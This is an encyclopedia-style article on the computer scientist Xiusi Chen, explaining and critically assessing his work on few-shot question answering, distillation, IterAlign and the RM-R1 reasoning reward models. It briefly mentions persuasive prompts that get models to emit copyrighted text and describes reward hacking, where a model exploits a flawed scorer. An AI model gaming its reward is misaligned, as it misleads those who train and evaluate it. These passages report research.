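# Xiusi Chen: career and research on language model reasoning and alignment

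## Education, research posts and collaborators

Xiusi Chen is a computer scientist who works on language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Most of his recent papers are about how well these models reason and how to align them, which means making them behave in line with people's intentions and values. He earned a Ph.D. at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC).

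In his best-known paper, *RM-R1* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues propose making reward models, which judge answers in order to train other models, reason at length before picking the better of two answers. Developers routinely use reward models to align language models, so a more accurate one is useful well beyond the group that built it. One of the team's reward models, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), had a higher average score over three benchmarks than the best earlier model in the comparison, which was five times its size. Chen, Gaotang Li and Ziqi Wang are equal first authors of the paper, which has twelve authors in total. It came out in May 2025 and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

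RM-R1 is the method most closely associated with Chen, and he lists it first among the selected publications on his home page. Other projects listed there have reached more people. Amazon Reviews 2023, a dataset for recommendation research, had passed 500,000 downloads by January 2026. A survey of scientific language models had more than 600 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) on the code-sharing site GitHub, where RM-R1 had a little over 100. But Chen is fifth of six authors on the dataset paper, and the survey reviews other people's work.

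### From Peking University to UIUC

Chen studied computer science at Peking University under Jun Gao. His home page mentions only a bachelor's degree, but his CV also lists a master's, with a thesis committee that Gao chaired and that included Bin Cui, Ming Zhang and Shuai Ma. His speaker page on Underline, a site for conference videos, lists both degrees. The CV has no degree dates, but Peking University awarded Chen graduate fellowships in 2015, 2016 and 2017, so the master's probably ran from 2015 to about 2018.

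Chen's research in those years was in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records. He worked with Gao and others on ATRank, a system that recommends items based on a user's past behavior, and with Jiawei Han of UIUC on methods for sorting documents by topic. He also spent a summer at UIUC with ChengXiang Zhai, but does not give the year. Zhai is one of five referees on Chen's CV and a co-author of a 2025 paper on mathematical modeling from Chen's time as a postdoc.

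Chen had begun his doctorate at UCLA by the summer of 2019, since he counts an internship that summer as part of it. His adviser was Wei Wang, whose interests include data mining, language processing, and computational biology and medicine. She has chaired UCLA's computer science department since July 2025, according to UCLA Samueli's *Q&A with Professor Wei Wang*. Wang also chaired Chen's thesis committee, which included the computer scientists Yizhou Sun and Kai-Wei Chang and the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham.

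Chen's dissertation is titled *One Step towards Autonomous AI Agents: Reasoning, Alignment and Planning*, according to the slides of the keynote talk *Data-Centric Knowledge-Enhanced Reasoning and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Chen, 2025). The dissertation most likely dates from 2024. Underline's page for two 2024 conference papers still describes Chen as a Ph.D. candidate, while the CV, whose latest download count is from September 2024, already lists the postdoc at the top.

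Chen held four internships in industry, one during the master's and three during the doctorate:

| Dates | Employer and group | Post |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2016 | Alibaba, DAMO Academy | Research intern |
| June to September 2019 | NEC Laboratories America, Data Science and System Security | Research intern |
| June to September 2022 | Amazon Search, PECOS team | Applied scientist intern |
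| June to December 2023 | Amazon Search, Query Understanding team | Applied scientist intern |

At UIUC, Chen joined Heng Ji's Blender Lab. Ji works on natural language processing, particularly extracting facts from text and other media and using structured knowledge to improve language models. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Heng Ji* page, she is also an Amazon Scholar and the founding director of a joint Amazon-Illinois center on conversational AI. Chen moved from a data-mining group to a language group, although his own papers had already shifted to language before he left Los Angeles.

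He announced on his home page that he would be on the job market from the fall of 2025. He was still at UIUC in June 2026, when the website of SURGeLLM, a workshop he helped organize, listed him as a postdoctoral research fellow there. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that tests how well AI systems plan when they have many software tools to choose from, also lists Chen and all his coauthors under UIUC.

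### Co-authors

Nearly everything Chen has published is joint work. Wang co-authored all six papers from Chen's time at UCLA on which Chen is sole first author. Jyun-Yu Jiang co-authored four of the six, two on question answering, one on large graphs and one on basketball tactics. Jiang and Chen had earlier worked together on tracking the COVID-19 pandemic through social media. Brantingham co-authored both basketball papers, as did Kun Jin and Mingyan Liu of the University of Michigan. A separate line of work, on forecasting quantities such as urban traffic, is mainly Jinliang Deng's, who led four papers with Chen as second author.

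Yu Zhang and Bowen Jin worked with Chen in both periods. Zhang and Chen were publishing together by 2021 on classifying documents with few labeled examples, and Jin joined them on a paper on the same topic in 2023. The three are equal first authors of the survey of scientific language models, and Zhang and Jin are also co-authors of RM-R1. By then Zhang had moved to Texas A&M University, and while there he too helped organize SURGeLLM.

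Since the move to UIUC, Chen's most frequent collaborator apart from Ji has been Cheng Qian. The ACL Anthology, an open archive of papers on language processing, lists thirteen papers from 2025 and 2026 on its author page *Xiusi Chen*. Ji is a co-author of ten and Qian of nine. Qian is first author of four of those nine, and other colleagues lead four more. Chen is listed third or later on all eight, so they reflect the group's program more than Chen's own. The ninth paper, DecisionFlow, presents a method for structured decision-making and has Chen, Qian and two others as equal first authors. Chen and Ji also worked with Gaotang Li and Hanghang Tong, both at UIUC, on RM-R1 and then on a study of training objectives.

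### Aims, talks and views on safety

Chen's stated ultimate goal is to build automated language agents that can assist people in many domains. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as looking something up or calling other software, instead of only replying. In the keynote he gives agents three core properties: they should reason well, follow human preferences and values, and plan ahead. The title of his dissertation has the same three parts. His basketball papers fit this scheme because he classes them as work on planning.

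In 2024 he gave two talks on reasoning and alignment, at the University of California, San Diego, in July and at UIUC in October. He gave six more talks in 2025. In May he gave a tutorial on using alignment to reduce copyright risk at NAACL, a language-processing conference. In August he gave the keynote at a workshop on language models for e-commerce and spoke at a meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He then spoke at ByteDance in September, the University of Texas at Dallas in October and Northeastern University in November. These last three talks covered data and algorithms for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, with applications to agents.

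He has also co-organized two workshops on structured knowledge, meaning information in forms such as tables and graphs. The first was at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025. He was one of fourteen organizers of the second, SURGeLLM, a full-day workshop held on July 3, 2026, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In its program, ACL describes the workshop as bringing together researchers in language processing, information retrieval, data management and visualization.

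On safety, one slide in Chen's keynote lists typical faults of language models: a false statement about Einstein's Nobel Prize, a logical slip about apples and oranges, text implying that some ethnic groups are less intelligent, and the disclosure of someone's address and phone number. Chen later groups these as hallucination (confident falsehood) and misalignment to human values. He also objects to aligning a model with principles developers have written in advance, because one fixed set of norms may transfer badly to another domain, culture or society. IterAlign, a paper he led at UCLA, addresses this by having a model propose the principles from observed failures.

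All of these are faults in a model's output that researchers can already collect and count. The slides do not cover the larger dangers some researchers fear, such as humans losing control of capable systems. Chen's joint papers have a similar focus. He is third of six authors on SafeSwitch, which detects harmful intent from signals inside a model, and third of seven on a study of how persuasive prompts can get models to produce copyrighted text.

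### How a language model learns from judgments

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of raw text. This is so costly that, as Chen notes in the keynote, most people start from a model that someone else has pre-trained. They then turn to fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the usual supervised form, each example is a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, and training lowers the loss

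$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability it gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model finds the example answer more likely. When the answers come from another model, usually a stronger one, the procedure is distillation. The answers may include a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before its final answer, and the student then learns to imitate the working too.

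Supervised fine-tuning shows the model what to write but never compares a good answer with a worse one. Preference pairs provide that comparison. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In an example from *RM-R1*, someone who keeps making mistakes at work asks whether to quit. The answer labeled better is sympathetic and suggests talking to a mentor. The other is just as fluent but says that the job may not be right for them and that not everyone is cut out for everything.

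A reward model learns from many such pairs to make the comparison itself. The classic kind gives each answer a single number, $r(x, y)$. A standard way to train it, the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that answer $a$ is better than answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ better than } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

If the sympathetic answer scores 2 and the harsh one 0, the model gives the first about an 88% chance of being better. Equal scores would give each a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred get high probabilities.

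Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the common version the goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows as the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, drifts from its starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When the preference labels come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

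The penalty matters because reward models make mistakes. The language model is trained on the reward model's scores, not directly on the pairs that people labeled, so it learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. If the reward model tends to overrate long answers, the language model's answers get longer.

A single number also doesn't show why one answer beat another. In their ICLR slides for *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast such scoring models with generative reward models, which read both answers and write out a judgment. Generative models can give reasons for their judgments, and they can compare answers using a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. But the 2025 paper describes the reasoning of earlier generative models as often superficial, and the best of them in its comparison averaged about a point below the best scoring model.

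## Research at UCLA: learning from little data and finding a model's faults

Chen's language papers from UCLA aim to improve a model without paying people to label much more data. In his CV, Chen lists them under alignment and reasoning with few resources. The models in these papers are now several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

### Question answering from a few examples

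Chen studied a question-answering task in which a model gets a passage and a question and has to find the answer, usually a short phrase in the passage. A labeled example contains all three. Systems at the time learned from large collections of these examples, which are expensive when only experts can write them. In few-shot question answering, a model learns from only a few, 16 to 128 in these papers. Answers are scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

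In *Gotta*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made extra training examples from the passages they already had. Their method finds names in each passage that match one of about 25 million entries in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. It then blanks out one name at a time, and the model has to fill in the blank. For example, one exercise from a passage about the Los Angeles Lakers hides the team's name, and another hides the city. The exercises have the same format as the real questions, so the model can train on both together.

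The main comparison was with FewshotQA, a 2021 method that fine-tunes the same 406-million-parameter model on the labeled examples alone. Across eight datasets and four training sizes, Gotta scored higher in 30 of 32 comparisons. The largest gain was on the trivia dataset TriviaQA with 16 examples, where F1 rose from 47.1 to 63.3, although Gotta's score there varied a lot between runs. It also mattered which words the exercises hid. When the team hid random phrases instead of names, that score fell to 53.2, and over all the data this version was not significantly better than FewshotQA.

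Gotta uses only the passages that come with the labeled examples. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MinPrompt*, drew on a dataset's whole body of raw text, and so had to choose which sentences to turn into questions. Their method works in five steps:

1. Software finds the named people, places and things in every sentence.
2. The method builds a graph in which each sentence is a point and a line joins any two sentences that mention the same name.
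3. It selects the sentence with the most lines, then removes that sentence and all its neighbors from the graph.
4. It recounts the lines between the remaining sentences and repeats step 3 until the graph is empty.
5. Templates turn the selected sentences into questions, with the names as answers.

Suppose three sentences mention the Lakers, and the third also mentions an arena that appears in a fourth. The third sentence has the most lines, so the method keeps it and drops the other three. The selected sentences form a dominating set, meaning that every sentence in the text is either selected or joined by a line to a selected one. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so an exact search usually takes far too long on a large graph. The step-by-step selection is fast, and Chen and colleagues prove that its result is at most $\ln \Delta + 2$ times the smallest size, where $\Delta$ is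 the largest number of lines at any one sentence. For TextbookQA, a dataset of questions on school science texts, the method cut 30,723 sentences to 1,116, which yielded 1,505 training examples.

With 16 labeled examples from TextbookQA, adding MinPrompt to FewshotQA raised F1 from 33.1 to 42.2. Choosing the same number of sentences at random gave 39.2, so about two-thirds of the gain came from having generated questions and one-third from using the graph to choose sentences. The average over all eight datasets rose much less, from 53.9 to 55.2, and on the biomedical dataset BioASQ the score fell from 62.7 to 57.2. The researchers suspect that the generated questions sometimes outweighed the real ones. The method assumes that a model learns much the same from two sentences about the same thing, which is doubtful if one is about where the Lakers play and the other is about what the team is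 worth.

Chen and colleagues did not compare MinPrompt with Gotta, although the two papers use the same eight datasets and the same FewshotQA scores. With 16 training examples, Gotta's published scores average about 58, three points above MinPrompt's, and Gotta is also ahead at the other three training sizes. Gotta, the earlier and simpler method, therefore seems to have worked better overall. General-purpose models can now answer most questions of this kind without task-specific training, so the problem is much less pressing than it was in 2023.

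### Learning from other models' explanations

Labeled answers show a small model what is correct but not why. *Beyond Answers* (Tian, Han et al., 2024) introduces TinyLLM, a method that adds the reasons by distilling them from two larger teacher models. The paper, whose original title included the name TinyLLM, appeared at the data-mining conference WSDM in 2025. Chen is the third of five authors and shares equal credit with Yijun Tian and Yikun Han.

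The tasks were multiple-choice questions about common sense and biomedicine. Each teacher saw the question, the options and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of why that answer was right. Showing it the answer made it less likely to argue for a wrong option. The small model, the student, then learned to do three things on request: give the answer, reproduce the first teacher's explanation and reproduce the second's. Its training loss adds these up,

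$$L = L_A + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m L_m,$$

where $L_A$ measures error on the correct answers, $L_m$ measures error in imitating teacher $m$'s explanations, and $\alpha_m$ sets how much that teacher counts. After training, the student can answer directly, without the teachers.

A student model with 780 million parameters averaged 73.9% over six datasets, while its teachers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.5% and 59.9%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the student also trained on the correct answers. Fine-tuning on those answers alone raised its average to 70.3%, well above both teachers, so the teachers' explanations added 3.6 points. Using both teachers helped a little, since the average was 71.9% when the team took several explanations from the stronger teacher alone.

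Later results were weaker. In *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University reran TinyLLM on four datasets with one to four teachers. Two teachers worked best for every size of student, but the largest student scored only 63.6% with two, compared with 63.2% for plain fine-tuning and 62.5% with four teachers. The researchers blame contradictory explanations, a problem that Tian and colleagues had listed as future work. They also used preset weights for the teachers, while the original team had tuned them, which may explain some of the difference. Training small models on a stronger model's reasoning has since become routine, but these results give little reason to keep adding teachers.

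### Scientific models, memory and basketball

Chen also worked on two 2024 projects about knowledge in language models. The survey of scientific language models covers more than 260 models that handle text, molecules, proteins and other scientific data. It compares how models in different fields are built and pre-trained, whereas earlier surveys tended to cover only one or two fields or a single type of data. *MEMORYLLM*, led by Yu Wang with Chen as third of twelve authors, seeks to update a model's knowledge, which normally stays fixed after training. It adds a large pool of memory inside the network, which the model can update with new information while losing older material only slowly. Today's assistants more often look up new facts instead.

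The basketball papers are about planning without trial and error, which was impossible because no public simulator of the game existed. ReLiable (2022), on which Chen is first of seven authors, used offline reinforcement learning, which here learns only from recorded games. *PlayBest* (2023), on which Chen is first of eight authors and shares equal credit with Wei-Yao Wang, used a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into realistic data. The team trained it on the movements of players and the ball in 480 NBA games, and trained a second network to predict how well a play will turn out and steer the first toward better plays. Generated plays earned an average of 0.447 per possession, on a scale where a two-point basket counts 2 and a turnover −1, while the real plays earned 0.045. But the second network also scored the plays it had steered. When the team made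 its influence a hundred times stronger, the average rose to 10.8, even though a three-point basket counts only 3, and the ball moved in physically impossible ways. Similarly, a language model trained with a flawed reward model can learn to produce bad answers that score highly.

### IterAlign: principles drawn from a model's failures

By 2023, developers had two well-known ways to align a language model. RLHF required people to compare large numbers of answers. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced much of that labor with a list of written principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. People still had to write the list in advance, and Chen objects to this.

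Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *IterAlign*, instead had a stronger model write the principles, in response to faults that the weaker model had just shown. Chen is first of eight authors, and he and Hongzhi Wen did the work as interns at Amazon. One cycle goes like this:

1. The model in training, known as the base model, answers a batch of test prompts designed to draw out bad answers. This practice is called red teaming.
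2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, marks each answer as acceptable or not.
3. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, reads the bad answers and the prompts that led to them, and writes specific principles to address the faults.
4. The base model revises its bad answers, taking the principles one at a time in random order.
5. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers makes the base model more likely to answer that way in future, without seeing the principles.

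The updated model then responds to the next batch. If GPT-3.5 finds no fault in a batch, the method skips the training, which happens more often as the common faults disappear. The principles also become narrower. For Vicuna 7B, an open model, the first round produced broad rules, such as one against supporting harmful, unethical or illegal actions. In round 78, GPT-4 wrote one that required accurate arithmetic. GPT-4 did not always produce a usable principle. One published example, for the larger Vicuna 13B, is mostly a remark that a message was neutral and contained nothing harmful.

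The team tried the method on three families of open models, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 was only pre-trained. Meta had aligned Llama 2-Chat by RLHF, using more than a million human annotations. Vicuna 1.5 had supervised fine-tuning on conversations shared by users, but no RLHF. The test prompts came from three public collections, the largest with about 39,000 records.

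There were two main benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The HHH evaluation has about 200 pairs of answers, and the model should prefer the more helpful, honest or harmless one. With the largest collection of test prompts, the scores changed as follows (in percent, with TruthfulQA in its multiple-choice form):

| Base model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | HHH before | HHH after |
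|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.3 | 52.9 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 61.8 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 81.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 53.5 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 62.8 | 63.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.6 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 76.5 |

The smaller models gained most, particularly those without RLHF. Several of the changes at 13 billion parameters are too small to mean much. Vicuna 13B's gain on HHH, for example, comes to about two pairs of answers. The team trained each model only once per collection and ran no significance tests. Human raters saw a bigger effect. Three annotators judged the 13B models' free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the share they found satisfactory rose from 28% to 56% for Llama 2-Chat and from 29% to 44% for Vicuna.

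Harmlessness improved the most. Vicuna 7B's harmlessness score on HHH rose from 79.3% to 93.1%, while its helpfulness and honesty scores fluctuated during training. Llama 2 7B became slightly less helpful by this measure. This is largely because most of the prompts probed for harmful answers, and the method can correct only the faults that its prompts bring out.

Chen and colleagues also argue that IterAlign can beat RLHF. Meta's RLHF raised Llama 2 7B's HHH score from 67.4% to 78.3%, and Chen and colleagues report 81.4% for IterAlign with one of the smaller prompt collections. That figure looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the model's score in the "other" category and the four category scores together imply an overall score of about 69%. If so, the best IterAlign result for this model is the 73.8% in the table, well short of RLHF. Vicuna 7B did finish above 78.3%, but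 it started from a higher score, so its result does not show that IterAlign adds more than RLHF. The results do support the more modest claim that IterAlign can noticeably improve a small model with no new human labels.

A more basic objection is that the principles depend on the stronger model's judgment. GPT-3.5 flags bad answers, GPT-4 writes rules to address them, and GPT-3.5 checks the revisions. If both models miss the same problem or share a cultural bias, nothing in the cycle will correct it. Every revised answer passed the check, which could mean that the revisions were good or that the check was too lenient. Chen and colleagues present the method as free of the biases of whoever proposes the principles, but it only replaces a human proposer with GPT-4. Chen's objection to fixed norms applies to GPT-4's norms too. The team concedes that the aligned model will probably be no safer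 than the stronger one.

IterAlign has one advantage over training on preference labels, which is that people could read its plain-language principles and remove bad ones before training. The team also suggests that experts in a field could replace GPT-4, but it tested neither option, so how much human review would improve the principles is unknown. Using models to find and correct other models' faults has since become common. Chen returned to machine-written criteria in RM-R1, where the reward model writes its own rubric before judging responses.

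## How RM-R1 judges answers, and how well

Chen and colleagues designed RM-R1 to avoid the superficial reasoning of earlier generative reward models. In their example of someone who keeps making mistakes at work, an ordinary language model overlooked the emotional harm in a harsh answer. The team trained RM-R1 to reason at length before judging an answer, as developers had done with models for math and code.

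RM-R1 is a set of six models in two families, each with versions at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. One family starts from Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a line of general-purpose open models from Alibaba. The other starts from Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its R1 model. Only the first family receives instructions to write a rubric.

### From prompt to verdict

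A Qwen-based RM-R1 model reads a prompt, two answers and a fixed set of instructions. It first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. Reasoning covers math, code and anything else that requires expert knowledge or several steps of inference, while chat covers open conversation, rewriting and safety questions. For a reasoning prompt, the model solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its own solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric to suit the question, weights each criterion and justifies its choices. In both cases, it then compares the two answers, quoting or summarizing them, and names a winner, since it cannot declare a tie.

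The paper's main example is a prompt asking for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends talking to a healthcare provider. RM-R1 classifies the prompt as chat and writes a rubric of accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity and organization (20%) and helpfulness (10%). Its stated reason for giving accuracy the most weight is that correct medical information is crucial. It picks B, partly because it rates two of the symptoms in A, skin lesions and vision loss, as not typical of the disease.

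The team gave the same pair to a model trained only with reinforcement learning. Its rubric covered relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), but not accuracy. It picked A on the grounds that it was better organized.

Chen and colleagues present RM-R1's judgment as the sounder one, but vision loss is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. RM-R1 therefore marked answer A down partly for a correct item. This is a good argument for written judgments, since a reader could not catch the mistake from a score alone. RM-R1 also doesn't score each criterion separately and add up the results, so its percentage weights may guide the verdict but do not determine it.

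### Training in two stages

The training data came to about 72,000 preference pairs from public collections, covering chat, safety, math and code. The team first discarded roughly 30% of the largest collection because, in that part, every worse answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn and no better answer did. A model could have identified every better answer there just by checking for the marker.

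The first stage, used only for the Qwen-based family, was distillation. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a reasoning trace for each of about 8,700 of the pairs. About 25% of the traces were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. The team gave these to OpenAI's o3 with the right answers, and o3 wrote corrected traces. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the reward model to imitate the finished set. Since o3 knew which answer had to win, some of its traces may justify that verdict without showing reasoning that would have led to it.

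The second stage was reinforcement learning on the other 64,000 or so pairs. The model being trained was the reward model. It received +1 for naming the labeled winner and −1 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. The team also tried a reward for correct formatting and saw no significant difference. They trained the DeepSeek-based models this way on all the pairs, without distillation.

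The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write seven judgments of each pair and compares them with one another. Judgment $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_7)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_7)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the seven rewards. Suppose five of the seven judgments are right. The mean reward is $(5 - 2)/7 \approx 0.429$ and the standard deviation is about 0.904, so each right judgment gets about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. Training makes the tokens of the right judgments more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a stronger push for whichever outcome is rarer. If all seven judgments are right, or all seven wrong, every reward equals the mean and the pair gives no signal. The algorithm also limits each update, by giving no further credit once a token's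 probability has moved 20% in the favored direction, and the usual penalty for drift applies.

### Results in 2025

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 on three benchmarks that measure how often a reward model prefers the answer labeled better. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small differences in content and ignores differences in style. RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and includes tasks with more than two answers. The strongest earlier model in the comparison was INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters that outputs only a score.

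| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek-based | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, Qwen-based | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 14B, DeepSeek-based | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

In the abstract of the ICLR version, Chen and colleagues claim that RM-R1 outperforms larger models by up to 4.9%. That matches its relative gain over GPT-4o, a difference of 3.8 points. An earlier version of the abstract put the figure at 13.8%.

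RM-R1's overall lead comes from RM-Bench, especially its math pairs, where the DeepSeek-based 32B model scored 91.8%, compared with 67.5% for GPT-4o and 65.6% for INF-ORM. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, the RM-R1 model scored 76.7%, while INF-ORM scored 44.8%, which is worse than guessing. INF-ORM is well ahead on RewardBench, and GPT-4o is slightly ahead on RMB.

The model with the highest average is never instructed to write a rubric, so rubrics cannot explain its lead. However, the 32B model that writes rubrics does better on RMB, which mostly covers everyday helpfulness and harmlessness.

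### What the reasoning adds

To test which parts of the method matter, the team added them one at a time to the 32B Qwen model and scored each version on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding rubrics then raised it to 90.1, sorting prompts into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8, and distillation raised it to 91.4. Reinforcement learning accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, and the other three parts added 0.6 or 0.7 points each, which is close to the noise on a test of this size. Chen and colleagues call the sorting, the distillation and the reinforcement learning all indispensable, which is more than these results support. They also write that distillation helps across the board, although it lowered the reasoning score from 96.3 to 95.2. Distillation did make training steadier. Without it, the 14B model's reward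 dropped sharply near the end of the run.

RewardBench shows little benefit from reasoning, though. When the team trained the same 32B model on the full data to pick the better answer without reasoning, it scored 90.9 on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1. It trailed RM-R1 by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and by 7.1 on RMB. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that reasoning helps, because the two models differ mainly in whether they reason.

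Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Reward Reasoning Models*. They trained reward models with the same +1 and −1 reward but without reasoning traces from a teacher model. Their 32B model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the DeepSeek-based RM-R1, while a control that gave verdicts without reasoning scored 90.4. Almost all of the benefit was in the reasoning category, where the model scored 98.3 and the control 90.9. Taking a majority vote over sixteen judgments of each pair raised the model's overall score to 91.9.

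Two other claims in *RM-R1* have weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues report that larger models gain more from the training, and say that this strongly supports a scaling law. However, they drew a straight line through results from only three model sizes and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters without training a model of either size. The evidence on reasoning length is stronger. They trained and tested a 14B model with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy improved as the limit rose.

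The other claim, argued mathematically in an appendix, is that reinforcement learning removes shortcuts better than imitation does. Suppose the shortcut of always preferring the longer answer gives the wrong verdict on 1% of the traces used for distillation but on 10% of cases in general. Dropping it lowers the error by only one percentage point for a model that imitates the traces, but by ten for a model trained by reinforcement learning on the full range of cases. The proof shows that such a gap must exist if only good traces are selected for distillation and the shortcut fails more often among the bad ones.

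That conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but it is less clear whether they hold for RM-R1. Its reinforcement learning uses the same pool of labeled pairs as its distillation, so a shortcut that works throughout the pool would earn +1 every time and survive both stages. The chat marker was such a shortcut in part of the data, and the team removed it by inspecting the data, not by reinforcement learning.

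### Independent tests and later rivals

RM-R1's reward depends only on the verdict, so a model can earn it with bad reasons. Chen and colleagues support their claim of interpretable judgments with a case study, not a measurement. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often reward models are right for the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then checked whether the reward model's reasons covered the same decisive points. The results on three benchmarks (HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, in that order) were as follows, in percent:

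| Model | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, Qwen-based | 75.1 / 87.1 / 65.6 | 32.9 / 18.3 / 30.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek-based | 73.2 / 84.2 / 64.9 | 50.7 / 25.0 / 46.5 |
| Guo and colleagues' 32B model | 74.7 / 88.5 / 65.1 | 59.0 / 36.7 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | 74.1 / 87.9 / 65.2 | 40.0 / 20.1 / 36.9 |
| R-Align 14B | 76.3 / 92.0 / 65.7 | 29.2 / 14.6 / 26.9 |
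| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9 / 93.1 / 68.7 | 12.5 / 5.1 / 8.7 |

The DeepSeek-based RM-R1, which had the best average in 2025, gave reasons that didn't match Gemini's for half its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The Qwen-based model's reasons matched much more often. Its rubrics and distilled traces may therefore improve its reasons more than its verdicts, although the two models also have different starting points. These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat, because there can be good reasons to prefer an answer other than Gemini's.

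The table also shows how quickly the field moved. Qwen3-14B, a newer general-purpose model less than half the size of RM-R1, was about as accurate without any special training as a judge. Lai and colleagues trained their own model on RM-R1's mix of data plus the HelpSteer3 training set, and rewarded it only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. It scored higher than both RM-R1 models on its reasons, and its verdicts were at least as accurate.

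In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of RM-R1 and try a different remedy. Their model is also trained to judge which of two written analyses is better. To judge a pair of answers, it writes eight judgments, compares the other seven with the one it is most confident in, and takes a vote among those that win. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 89.2 on RewardBench, 82.7 on RM-Bench and 73.3 on RMB. Its average of 81.7 is about the same as the 81.5 of an RM-R1 model four times its size. Most of the catching up was due to a better starting model, Qwen3-8B, which already averaged 79.1. Their method also generates fifteen texts per pair, while RM-R1 generates one.

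Qin and colleagues also claim a 10.2-point improvement over leading reward models in picking the right answer regardless of answer order. Their results show that the gain, from 54.3% to 64.5%, is over their own 4B starting model. This suggests that answer order can still sway such judges badly, but it is not evidence about RM-R1.

Other developers have built on RM-R1. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a very large language model, describes a reward model that follows RM-R1's principles and reuses its general preference data. Its developers added 19,000 examples from online shopping. They also allowed a third verdict, a tie, because they saw RM-R1's forced choice as a limitation.

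### Cost and use in training

Long judgments take a lot of time and computation, but Chen and colleagues do not measure how much. They propose that the reward model could judge one batch of answers while the language model writes the next. The waiting time would then be that of the slower task instead of the sum of both, though the total computation would stay the same.

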